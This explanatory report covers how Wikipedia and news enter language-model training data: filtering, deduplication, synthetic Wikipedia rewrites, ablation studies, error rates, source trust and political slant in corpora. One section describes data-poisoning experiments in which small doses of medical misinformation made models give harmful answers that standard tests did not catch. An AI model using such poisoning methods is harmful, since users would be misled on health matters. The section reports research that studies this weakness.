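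Filter scores can also determine how often a model trains on a page. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model trained on web text that NVIDIA had sorted into quality tiers. The developers repeated the highest tier for several epochs and left out the large medium tier.

Filtering may become less common. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions. With enough passes over the data, models of 330 million parameters or more predicted text better after training on the unfiltered sample. The samples held at most 10 billion tokens, a thousandth of a large developer's corpus, so this is an early sign at best. If the result holds at full scale, filters mainly save computing time, and a developer with plenty of computing power could keep text that filters now remove, such as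 rural school newspapers.

### Copies that survive deduplication

Unless the developer removes duplicates, the model trains again on each mirrored Wikipedia article, quoted paragraph or reprinted agency story. *The Pile* (2021), which describes a widely used open corpus, reports duplicate rates of 26% in the corpus's Common Crawl pages and 28% in another web collection.

Its developers counted two documents as duplicates if their estimated Jaccard similarity reached 0.5. Jaccard similarity is the amount of text that two documents share, divided by all the distinct text in both. A 1,000-word Wikipedia article and a mirror site's copy with a 100-word menu share 1,000 words out of 1,100, a similarity of 0.91, so the filter removes one of them. A 400-word agency story and a local paper's article that prints half of it and adds 200 new words share 200 words out of 600, or 0.33, so both stay. Real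 systems compare short runs of words, but the arithmetic is similar. A paragraph quoted in a long blog post would score lower still.

Whole-document deduplication therefore removes mirrors fairly well but misses partial copies. Its scope also varies. OpenAI looked for near-duplicates both within and across GPT-3's sources. The Pile's developers searched only within the two web collections because they ran short of memory, so a mirrored Wikipedia article could stay in the corpus beside the original. *LLaMA* removed repeated lines from its web text, which can catch a reprinted paragraph inside an otherwise new page. *PashtoCorp* (Rahman, 2026), a corpus of Pashto, the main language of southern and eastern Afghanistan, removed only documents whose text matched exactly apart from capitals and spacing. This eliminated 356,943 documents but would miss a copy of an article with one word changed.

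None of these methods detects an agency story that a reporter has completely rewritten. Judging by Chang and colleagues' experiment, this is probably the kind of repetition that helps a model most.

### Wikipedia rewritten by AI

Developers now produce such rewordings deliberately. *AFCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Tencent that starts with about 6.7 million English Wikipedia articles. A language model extracts 312.7 million single facts from them, almost half of which come from lists, tables and the summary boxes beside articles. The same model checks each fact against its source passage, then uses the facts that pass to write summaries, paraphrases, continuations, and questions with answers. From the sentence about the Mejia power station, it might produce a question whose answer is "Durlabhpur" and a short paragraph that mentions the place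 in passing. The system produced 142 million pieces of text.

The check compares a fact only with Wikipedia, so an error in the article passes and may reappear in several forms. The system can also add mistakes. When the team reviewed the output for 500 articles, 94.1% of the extracted facts were correct.

The team then further trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on 20 billion tokens of this text. Its accuracy on PopQA, a test of facts about both famous and obscure subjects, rose from 23.1% to 29.8%. Accuracy rose from 25.1% to 38.2% for subjects with fewer than 100 page views a month, but fell from 50.6% to 49.9% for those with more than 10,000. The rewriting had the most effect on obscure subjects, where the training data is least likely to include a second account that disagrees with Wikipedia's.

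When Wang and colleagues replaced just 5 billion of the ordinary tokens in a 100-billion-token mid-training run with synthetic ones, PopQA accuracy was 26.1%, compared with 23.2% without them. The average over twelve general tests also improved by about one point, though five of the twelve got worse. The team acknowledges that the synthetic text inherits Wikipedia's over-representation of some regions, languages and groups, and may amplify it, but they did not try to correct for this.

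*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) generated a trillion tokens from 6 million Wikipedia articles, more than 200 times the length of the encyclopedia. But in a smaller experiment, the model got worse at answering questions about the original articles as more were added.

Rewriting also changes which details a model encounters. Wang and colleagues ran two older rewriting methods on the same articles and found that the output included 73% and 77% of a sample of the facts, compared with 85% for the new system. The older methods tended to lose minor people, entries in lists and exact dates. One of these methods comes from Nemotron-CC, a corpus of Common Crawl text that NVIDIA filtered and partly rewrote. One of its five standard instructions is to rewrite a web page in the style of Wikipedia. A hobbyist's page about steam engines can therefore lose its author's doubts and jokes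 and reach a model written like an encyclopedia article.

This material is popular because models trained on it do well on tests. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites NVIDIA's comparisons of 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens from a different web corpus. The model trained on the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC averaged 60.1 on ten tests, against 53.2 for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu. The paper suggests that the varied wording in Nemotron-CC is one likely reason.

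### Tests built from Wikipedia

Researchers have built many standard tests from Wikipedia, including SQuAD and HotpotQA. This was already a problem in 2020, when OpenAI dropped four language-modelling tests for GPT-3 because their text came from Wikipedia and was all in the training data.

Benchmarks also influence what goes into a corpus. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the developers trained several small models on each candidate mix of data and used the results to predict how a large model would perform. They then trained a larger model on the most promising mix and scored it on key benchmarks. If a benchmark's questions come from Wikipedia, a mix with more Wikipedia in it should score higher, and developers will tend to choose it even if nobody set out to give Wikipedia more weight.

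*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar process for mid-training, with quick trials to find datasets that improve particular skills. The final mix includes "Wiki To RCQA", a dataset of synthetic questions and answers that makes up 3.0% of the 100 billion tokens, far more than Wikipedia's own share of the main pretraining mix. The developers removed test questions from the training data, which prevents a model from memorising them, but articles that contain the answers can stay.

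We can only guess how strongly this favours Wikipedia today. Mathematics and programming count for a lot in current tests, and Wikipedia is little help with either. But the tests do make the evidence harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues reported gains on four tests, including HotpotQA, whose questions are about Wikipedia, and a model trained on rewritten Wikipedia ought to do better at those.

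### What happens when researchers leave Wikipedia out

The most direct way to measure a source's effect is to train a model without it. Longpre and colleagues did this with the Pile, dividing it into nine groups of sources. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on everything and nine more that each left out one group, then compared the models on 27 sets of questions.

Removing Wikipedia, which made up 2.1% of the data, lowered the average score by 0.3% and the score on questions drawn from Wikipedia by 1.3%. Removing Common Crawl, which made up 26.9%, lowered them by 4.8% and 3.2%. Relative to its size, Wikipedia mattered about five times as much as Common Crawl for the Wikipedia questions, but slightly less for the average score. According to the researchers, web pages and books cover many of the same topics, so much of the information remains when its most obvious source is removed.

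Those small differences may be mostly noise. Removing legal documents lowered performance on the Wikipedia questions by 2.7%, twice as much as removing Wikipedia did, and the content of court opinions doesn't easily explain that. Many of the questions also came with a passage to read, so they tested comprehension more than stored facts. Removing Wikipedia had a clearer effect on tone. The toxicity score of the model's output rose by 4.2 points, presumably because the remaining text had less calm, formal prose.

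Rahman found a much larger effect in experiments with Pashto. Wikipedia supplied 0.7% of the documents in the corpus. Rahman further trained an existing multilingual model on the corpus, leaving out one group of sources each time, then tested how well it could pick out names of people, places and organisations. The score, which combines how many names a model finds with how many of its guesses are right, was 19.6% with the full corpus and 10.3% without Wikipedia.

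Wikipedia probably matters more in a language with little other text, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The test, WikiANN, was built from Wikipedia, so removing Wikipedia took away the kind of text that the test uses. The model without Wikipedia also had only 400 steps of training, against 750 for the full version, and Rahman ran each removal only once. Scores vary a lot when a model has just 100 sentences to learn the task from. The original model, which had no further training, averaged 19.0%, and its results typically varied by 4.7 points between runs. The model without Wikipedia did much worse, and the lack of Wikipedia cannot by itself explain this, because the original model had not trained on any of the corpus. Removing scanned books or radio news also brought the score down to about 13%.

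Better-controlled experiments remove training text about particular facts. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers removed Persian text about certain subjects to test whether a model could carry the facts over from English. Removing a similar amount of random text as a control hardly changed accuracy, as long as the relevant evidence stayed in. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that adding documents about a fact generally helped a model learn it and removing them generally hindered it. There were exceptions in both directions, including facts that a model learned even after the researchers removed the documents they could find.

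A convincing test of Wikipedia's effect would borrow from these designs. It would train one model without Wikipedia, its copies and its rewritten versions, train another without the same amount of other text, and compare the two on questions that did not come from Wikipedia. For a leading commercial model, this would take at least two very expensive training runs.

Outsiders cannot even roughly estimate Wikipedia's effect on OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's models, because they do not know how many times the models train on it, how much of it the companies save for the final phase, what examples their filters learn from, or how much of their synthetic text started as an encyclopedia article. Heavy training on Wikipedia also does not guarantee that a model can recall its contents. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) tested open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters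 on subjects sampled from Wikipedia, and they could recall only about half. The largest commercial models very likely recall more, but that would not show whether they learned it from Wikipedia or from one of the many sites that repeat it.

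## How often are Wikipedia and news wrong, and do models learn the errors?

About 3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact in the encyclopedia, and people named in American newspaper stories have reported mistakes in more than half of those stories. Models can learn these mistakes, mainly when many pages repeat the same one or when few pages cover the subject. They also produce errors that nobody published, and researchers can seldom tell whether a model learned an error or made it up.

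### Contradictions and hoaxes in Wikipedia

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, randomly sampled 700 facts (short statements that can each be checked separately) from the English Wikipedia of 1 November 2024. Their system, CLAIRE, used a language model to look up ambiguous names and technical terms and to search the rest of Wikipedia for passages that might contradict each fact. It flagged 44 facts, and the researchers checked these by hand and confirmed that 23, or 3.3% of the sample, were inconsistent with other passages. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be from 1.6% to 5.0%, or roughly 38 million to 122 million facts across the encyclopedia.

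One contradiction the team found concerns the Brazilian architect Lúcio Costa. The article on his colleague Oscar Niemeyer gave Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gives his birth date as February 1902, which would make him 34. In another case, a table dated a French dukedom to 1492, the year the first duke was born, but he received the title in 1515. The team also collected 331 contradictions from articles that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important. More than half involved numbers, and in 23% of all cases the two numbers differed by exactly one, often in a date.

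The 3.3% is a minimum rate of contradiction, because CLAIRE can miss passages that disagree. It differs from the error rate because when two statements conflict, one of them is usually right, and that may be the sampled fact. If half of the 23 facts were wrong, the method would have found errors in only about 1.6% of the sampled facts. But it also misses errors that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts, such as a false statement that appears in a single article or one that editors have copied consistently into ten. The real error rate is therefore probably higher than contradictions alone suggest, though nobody knows by how much.

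The paper also gives figures by subject, from 5.6% for mathematics to 17.7% for history. These are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 3.3%, and 23 confirmed cases are too few to rank subjects.

A hoax can last for years on Wikipedia if nothing contradicts it. In May 2005, someone created an article about Jar'Edo Wens, supposedly an Australian Aboriginal god of earthly knowledge and physical might. No such god exists, and the name looks like "Jared Owens" spaced differently. Editors didn't delete the article until March 2015, and by then a book on atheism had included him in a list of gods. CLAIRE would probably have missed the hoax, because there was no reason for another article to say that he didn't exist. Editors remove most vandalism much sooner.

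Wikipedia's contradictions also affect tests of language models. Semnani and colleagues found that 4.0% of the answers in AmbigQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, conflict with something else in the encyclopedia, as do 7.3% of the claims marked as supported in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking test. A model that had learned the correct version from another article could lose a point for giving it.

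### Why errors in news outlast their corrections

Since the 1930s, journalism researchers have measured accuracy by sending stories to people named in them and asking them what is wrong. In 2005, Scott Maier of the University of Oregon published the largest such American survey, which covered 4,800 people named in stories from 14 newspapers. They found errors in 61% of local news and feature stories, including problems with emphasis or missing context. In a 2012 comparison, Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl counted only factual errors and found them in 48% of American stories, 52% of Italian ones and 60% of Swiss ones.

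These percentages look far worse than Wikipedia's, but they count stories and not facts. Suppose that a story contains 30 facts and each has a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.98³⁰ = 0.45, or 45%.

An error rate of about 2% per fact would therefore produce something close to the American result. The surveys have other limits. The people named in a story know only their own part of it and may dislike how it portrays them. The surveys also covered newspapers from more than a decade ago.

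Newspapers correct few of these errors. In a 2007 study, Maier found that newspapers ran corrections for only about 2% of the stories in which people had identified factual mistakes. This was partly because most of those people never told the newspaper.

Even a corrected error can survive in a training corpus. Newspapers normally correct an online article by editing it and adding a note, but a crawler may have already saved the wrong version, and Common Crawl does not update its old snapshots. In print archives, the correction is a separate item published on another day, often a single sentence that gives someone's right age or job title and barely mentions the story.

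### How often a fact has to appear

Most individual errors appear rarely in the training data, and models learn rare claims badly, whether they are true or false. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000. The counts are rough, because only a third of the 300 documents the researchers sampled and read contained enough information to answer the question.

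Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the web corpus C4, then trained another on C4 without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the full corpus. The two models scored about the same on questions that had only a few, because the first model had not learned those answers either.

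Chang and colleagues' experiment with invented facts suggests why. Training on a fact raised the probability the model gave it, but this gain then shrank by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in the number of training steps since. If this trend continues, the gain eventually reaches zero. When a fact's appearances are so far apart that each gain disappears before the next one, the gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. The researchers call the interval beyond which this happens the learnability threshold. They estimated it by extending the trend, and they expect it to vary between kinds of fact.

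If they are right, a mistake on one obscure page will usually have no visible effect on a model's answers, but a model may learn a mistake as well as it learns the capital of France when hundreds of sites repeat it. For an obscure subject such as a village mayor, a Wikipedia article may be the only detailed page, and if it is wrong, the model has no better account to learn from.

These experiments used old models, and larger ones learn more from each exposure. However, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), concludes that larger models do better on average but still fail on facts that rarely appear. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with reworded Wikipedia facts, a model with 32 billion parameters answered only 29% of the PopQA questions correctly beforehand and 37% afterwards.

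### A wrong birth year and its copies

Suppose a minor politician was born in 1954, but her Wikipedia article gives the year as 1945. Eight other websites have copied the article, while three pages that do not depend on Wikipedia have the right year.

Training pushes a model towards matching these proportions. If the model gives 1945 a probability of p and 1954 the remaining 1 − p, its total loss over the twelve pages is

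loss = −9 ln p − 3 ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = 9/12, or 75%. A chatbot that always chose the more likely year would then answer 1945 every time, rather than three times in four.

The result depends on what the developer does with the pages.

| What the model trains on | Passages with 1945 | Passages with 1954 | Probability of 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve pages once | 9 | 3 | 75% |
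| The pages left after deduplication removes six of the eight copies | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| The same pages, with the Wikipedia article used four times | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| The same, but with Wikipedia corrected and the two copies still wrong | 2 | 7 | 22% |

Forgetting and rewording also affect real training, but the example shows why copying matters so much. If the nine wrong pages had each given a different year, 1954 would have been the most common answer even though only three pages gave it.

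Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the difference between scattered and consistent errors. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the mistakes were random, and in another they all followed the same false rule. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with that of every wrong solution that the same kind of mistake could produce:

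share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P(wrong))

A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%. A model of 86 million parameters scored 59% when the mistakes were random, a slight preference for the truth, and 49% when they followed the false rule. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of comparisons when 80% did.

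Krestnikov did something similar with 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. He replaced names consistently, so that France, for example, always became Japan, and trained models on an even mix of true and altered text. The models scored the true version of a new paragraph higher in 46% to 49% of cases, no better than chance.

However, one consistent false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a problem, did slightly worse than the correct answer, and Krestnikov cannot fully explain why. The models were also tiny and had learned almost nothing else. A large model's training data might also say that the politician finished school in 1972, which would make 1945 look unlikely. The experiments suggest that when an isolated detail has no such clue, a model has little protection against an error that everyone has copied from the same place.

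### Models learn which sources to believe

Models seem to give some kinds of text more weight than others. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people, wrote conflicting biographies of each in different styles, and trained the open model Llama 2 on them. When a newspaper-style text and a social media post gave different birth dates, the model assigned a higher probability to the date in the newspaper-style text in 77.6% of cases. The figure was only 52.5% for employers and averaged 60.7% across five kinds of fact. Newspaper and scientific styles were about even. The model favored text with correct spelling over text with spelling mistakes in 59.5% of cases.

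The preference for newspapers was stronger in larger models. Li and colleagues think it arises because claims in newspaper style usually match the rest of the corpus, so a model learns to give claims in that style more weight. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers and made most other documents agree with one group. The model then favoured that group's claims about new people, even though no other document supported either group's claims about them. When other documents supported both groups equally, the model had almost no preference.

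Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a related effect using random strings of letters as source labels. The reliable label marked statements that fitted the other training data, and the unreliable label marked statements that conflicted with it. When later trained on new statements, the model learned more from those with the reliable label. The difference was small and became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. It remains unclear why, on a direct test of what the names in the new statements stood for, the model did better with statements under a label it had never seen than with those under the reliable one.

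Both studies gave extra training to existing models or used artificial data, so they do not show how strong the effect is when a large model first trains on the web. A strong effect should help a model ignore rumours on social media. It would do little to stop the model learning the politician's wrong birth year, because the Wikipedia article is also formal, well spelled and mostly in agreement with other sources. A model that had learned to trust Wikipedia would probably learn its mistakes more readily too.

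Models have similar preferences among documents in their prompts. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models and found that they preferred information from governments and newspapers to that from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible claim was enough to reverse this preference. None of the models in *The SMeL Test* (2025) consistently relied on the right source when documents disagreed. Llama models tended to follow the first document, and GPT-4o often followed the last. Newer models may be better at choosing the right source.

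### Adding false text in measured doses

Several experiments have added a known amount of false text to training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to make harmful medical errors. In one experiment, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with about 2,000 false articles on vaccines increased harmful output by 4.8%. The affected models did as well as the others on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem. The study simulated a deliberate attack, but models would learn honest mistakes in the same way.

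A dose given as a share of the whole corpus, such as 0.001%, is a poor measure of how much false text it takes to mislead a model about a subject. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that dose would be 100 million tokens, which is a lot of text about vaccines. The amount of other text on the subject probably matters more. When Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile, words related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common, and the names of particular medicines were among the rarest. A small number of bad articles could make up most of the training text about one of those medicines.

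A model that learns to repeat a false answer may still give the true one when the question is asked differently. In one experiment from *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), researchers removed the true answers about eleven targets from the training data and added 800 false examples for each. Two small models then gave the false answer to all 55 direct test prompts, including 11 that supplied the truth. But the larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still gave the true answer to 10 of 11 questions asked in the reverse direction and 9 of 11 multiple-choice questions. It also rejected all 11 false statements when asked about them.

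The same researchers tried an early version of a card game in which the right choice depended on knowing a capital city. At a dose of 1,000, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose the card matching the false capital 8.3% of the time, compared with 4.4% after clean training. The model was weak at the game to begin with, choosing the true card only about 55% of the time. Still, the result resembles O'Neill and colleagues' finding that models could often recite invented facts without being able to apply them.

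These experiments can expose models to errors in a much more concentrated form than anything on the web. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes extra training only on text about a set of disputed facts, with the false version making up between 10% and 100% of it. Those proportions are realistic for an obscure subject, as the politician's birth year shows. But in ordinary training, a model processes an enormous amount of unrelated text between mentions of a fact, and can forget the fact in the meantime.

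Outside such experiments, false text often has less effect than its quantity would suggest. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) examined documents in open corpora that mention disputed medical treatments and found that, in some corpora, a substantial share supported the treatments. General-purpose assistants still rejected the disputed claims in 85% of their answers to direct questions and supported them in 10%. Models with extra medical training supported them in 17% of answers, and in 27% when the question was worded as if the claim were true. Post-training may explain some of the resistance, since developers train assistants to be careful about medicine, but they are unlikely to do the same for obscure facts such as the ages of Brazilian architects.

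### Old versions of Wikipedia

A model can also learn an error that Wikipedia's editors fixed years ago. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions, from April 2016 to April 2023, of about 5,000 heavily edited articles. They measured how well various models predicted each version using perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the month with the lowest perplexity shows which version of Wikipedia a model learned best.

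For the RedPajama model, that month was in mid-2019, although its developers had included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched its training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Most of the old text came from Common Crawl, where a snapshot from 2023 contains many pages that were copied from Wikipedia years earlier and never updated.

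Deduplication removed fewer of these copies than one might expect. Some remaining pairs in C4 differed only in spacing, and some outside C4 differed only in citation numbers. The Falcon models' developers excluded every wikipedia.org page from their web corpus, but the researchers still found Wikipedia articles in it that other sites had copied.

Models trained on The Pile, by contrast, best predicted the version from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the corpus. The Pile's developers had included that copy three times, with relatively little web text to outweigh it. When the same kind of model was trained on a deduplicated version of The Pile, without the repeated articles, the best match moved to an earlier date. Upweighting a recent copy can therefore make a model more current.

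The models that could be tested on *New York Times* articles, which rarely change after publication, knew the news up to about when their web data ended. An old news story can still mislead a reader who takes it for a current one, but it usually carries a date. An old Wikipedia article is written in the present tense, and a copy on another site may not show when it was made.

The models in the study date from 2021 to 2024, and current developers may have cleaner data. But some still use old crawls. NVIDIA's English snapshots go back to 2013, when the hoax article on the god Jar'Edo Wens was still online. If a crawler fetched the article and a filter kept it, a model could still train on it more than a decade after Wikipedia's editors deleted it.

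### Inherited and invented errors

An inherited error is a false statement that a model learned from its training text. An invented error is a plausible but false statement that the model made up in place of a fact it had not learned. The two look the same to someone using a chatbot.

Models would still make up false facts even if every page on the web were correct. A base model is well calibrated if statements it gives a 30% chance are true about 30% of the time. In 2024, Kalai and Vempala proved that such a model must make up facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, at a rate close to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If one birthday in five appears only once, the model will get roughly one in five wrong. The number of facts seen once is a good guide to how many the model has never seen, and it can only guess at those. A chatbot can avoid these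 errors by declining to answer.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, write about a million encyclopedia articles without looking anything up. Another model split articles into single claims and compared them with Wikipedia's article on the same subject. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and did not contain enough information to judge the other 30.5%. About 43% of the subjects had no Wikipedia article. Where the researchers could find evidence on other reputable websites, it supported 57.6% of the claims about these subjects.

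The low rate of contradiction may be an overestimate. In 99 verdicts that a person reviewed, the checking model had labelled 33 claims as contradicted, but the reviewer counted only 24. The large group of unsupported claims is harder to interpret. Some are probably made up, and others are true details that the model learned elsewhere and Wikipedia leaves out.

*LLMpedia* can't show how many errors GPT-5 mini inherited from Wikipedia, because it uses Wikipedia as the standard for what is true. The check would have counted the mistake about Lúcio Costa's age as correct if the model's article on Oscar Niemeyer had repeated it, and the right age as an error if the model had learned it from another source.

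To confirm that a model learned a wrong answer from its training data, researchers would have to search the data for pages that contain the same mistake, retrain the model without them, and see whether the answer changed. Retraining is expensive, so studies rarely get past the search. *Diagnosing our datasets* matches models' medical claims to supporting documents by searching for pairs of keywords, so it does not identify which documents a model learned from. Kandpal and colleagues did train a second model, but to explain the first model's correct answers rather than its mistakes.

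A distinctive error is easier to trace than a common one. A model could guess a wrong birth year, but it is very unlikely to invent an Aboriginal god called Jar'Edo Wens, so if it describes him, he almost certainly appeared in its training data. The source could still be the Wikipedia article, a copy of it, the book on atheism or a news story about the hoax.

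## Do the political leanings of Wikipedia and news carry into models?

They probably do to some extent, though nobody has measured how much. In the open training corpora that researchers have checked, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by at least three to two, and usually by more. Extra training on partisan text can shift the political lean of a model's answers, and many chatbots score left of centre on political questionnaires. But the chatbots' lean could come from post-training as well as from the corpus, and the studies of training data don't separate the effect of Wikipedia or news from that of other web pages. Most of this research is American and uses "left" and "right" to mean roughly the positions of Democrats and Republicans.

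### Wikipedia and Britannica on the same subjects

It is hard to say how slanted an article is without a neutral one to compare it with. Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, got round this by comparing Wikipedia with another encyclopedia, Britannica. They adapted a method that the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro had developed for newspapers. It uses 1,000 phrases that one party in Congress favours more than the other. Democrats tend to say "estate tax", for example, where Republicans say "death tax". An article's slant is below zero if it leans towards the Democrats' phrases and above zero if it leans towards the Republicans'. Its bias is the size of the slant in either direction:

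bias = |slant|

The comparison covered 3,918 pairs of articles on American politics, as they stood on 8 June 2012. Both encyclopedias leaned Democratic on average, and Wikipedia leaned slightly further. In 19 of 23 subject categories the difference in slant was not statistically significant. Wikipedia was more Democratic on civil rights, corporations and government, and more Republican on immigration.

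Much of the overall difference came from length. Wikipedia's articles averaged 4,113 words and Britannica's 1,778, so Wikipedia's had more room for partisan phrases. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly closer to neutral than Britannica. The per-word figure is probably the better guide for training data, because a model learns from every token. By this measure, replacing Wikipedia with the same amount of Britannica would not make a corpus more neutral.

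Wikipedia articles with more revisions were less biased, and the most heavily revised differed little from their Britannica counterparts. But the average article in the sample had 1,924 revisions, and that was not enough to remove the difference.

The data are now 14 years old, and phrase counts detect only some kinds of slant. Johnson and colleagues note that 60% of English Wikipedia's articles on American politics contained none of the phrases. The method also misses what an encyclopedia leaves out. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which the slant of the whole topic came largely from gaps in coverage rather than from the existing articles. An encyclopedia could describe each scandal it covers fairly and still cover more of one party's scandals than the other's.

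### Harsher words about the right

In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, Rozado (2024) measured the tone in which Wikipedia uses political terms. He took 1,628 terms from existing lists, including the names of politicians, judges, journalists and news outlets. He then sampled Wikipedia paragraphs containing each term and had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, classify the term's use as positive, neutral or negative.

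On average, the paragraphs were more negative about people on the right. This was true of American presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, and of Western prime ministers. Anger and disgust appeared more often around right-leaning names, and joy around left-leaning ones. Rozado calls the tendency "mild to moderate". He found no meaningful difference for British members of parliament or American think tanks.

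A difference in sentiment may reflect how people behaved rather than bias. A paragraph about a governor's bribery conviction will sound negative however carefully editors word it. Rozado considers a narrower objection, that conservatives may say more negative things, which Wikipedia then reports. He replies that the evidence for this is mixed, and that he told the model to judge how the text used each name, so a politician's own angry words should not count. Neither reply covers cases like the bribery conviction, where the text is negative because of what the politician did.

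To check his method, Rozado confirmed that Nelson Mandela's name appears mostly in positive paragraphs and that of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, mostly in negative ones. Few people would call that bias, so the method evidently picks up deserved reputations as well as unfair wording. The study therefore cannot show how much, if any, of the gap between left and right is explained by the conduct of the people named.

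A negative article may also be following Wikipedia's neutrality rule, if its reliable sources are mostly critical. Johnson and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use sentiment analysis only on closely matched texts, such as an article and the sources it cites. They also urge caution about using language models as judges, partly because most commercial models were trained on Wikipedia. For example, GPT-3.5 might rate a bland sentence as negative because of what it had already learned about the person the sentence mentions. Johnson and colleagues have ties to the Wikimedia Foundation, so they are not disinterested, but following their advice would make a critic's study more convincing too.

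Because Wikipedia follows its sources, it passes on whatever slant they have. *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* found that the news outlets English Wikipedia cites lean moderately liberal, and that their factual reliability did not explain the lean. However, the researchers could assign a political score to only 16.6% of all citations. It is also unclear whether editors prefer liberal outlets or liberal outlets publish more of the coverage that editors need. The answer would matter to anyone trying to reform Wikipedia, but it does not change the text a model is trained on.

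### The American dispute over Wikipedia

Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia in 2001, accuses it of abandoning neutrality in favour of a left-leaning or "establishment" view. Republicans in Congress have made similar complaints. In August 2025 James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, and Nancy Mace, who chairs its cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation demanding information. Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025) calls this an attempt to expose volunteers' identities and argues that under the First Amendment, Congress has no authority to investigate a private website's editorial decisions.

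The dispute has continued. Wikipedia blocked its co-founder Larry Sanger in June 2026, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Wikipedia Blocks Co-Founder Larry Sanger After Bias Reform Campaign* (2026). In November, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, City Journal, criticised a new history of the encyclopedia. RealClearPolitics' *Wikipedia's War on Neutrality* (2026), which links to the article, summarises the complaint as the book's neglect of a "well-documented progressive bias".

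The critics have some evidence in Rozado's figures and in research he cites, which found that Wikipedia's process for arbitrating disputes between editors favoured left-of-centre views. But he also cites reports of bias against left-of-centre politicians, and neither his study nor Greenstein and Zhu's found a large average slant. The defenders can point to studies, cited by Johnson and colleagues, in which slant on American politics fell steadily over Wikipedia's first ten years and articles became more moderate as people with opposing views edited them. The First Amendment argument is about what Congress may do, not whether the articles are slanted.

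Part of the disagreement is over what counts as neutral. Critics compare how Wikipedia treats the two parties, while Wikipedia's neutrality rule requires articles to reflect their sources. If the sources lean one way, an article can follow the rule and still treat the parties unequally.

### Left and right in the training data

Wikipedia makes up so little of a typical corpus that the other text could easily outweigh its slant. News does not have a single slant. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that the language of American newspapers tends to match the politics of their readers, so the slant of the news in a corpus depends on which outlets it includes.

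Tanise Ceron and colleagues have tried to measure the balance of whole corpora. In work that first appeared in 2025 and that they have since extended, they sampled the training data of three families of open models, Olmo, Falcon and Pythia. Language models labelled each document left, right or neutral, based on its wording, the policies it supports and what it emphasises or omits. These are the results for Olmo 2:

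| Training data | Documents sampled | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining corpus | 299,915 | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Mid-training corpus | 200,000 | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| Example conversations for post-training | 193,447 | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| Preference data for post-training | 313,609 | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

Over 90% of the documents in every dataset were neutral. In the pretraining data for the newer Olmo 3 and the other two families, the team found 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In Olmo 3's post-training data, the ratio was 6.3 to 1 in the example conversations and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data.

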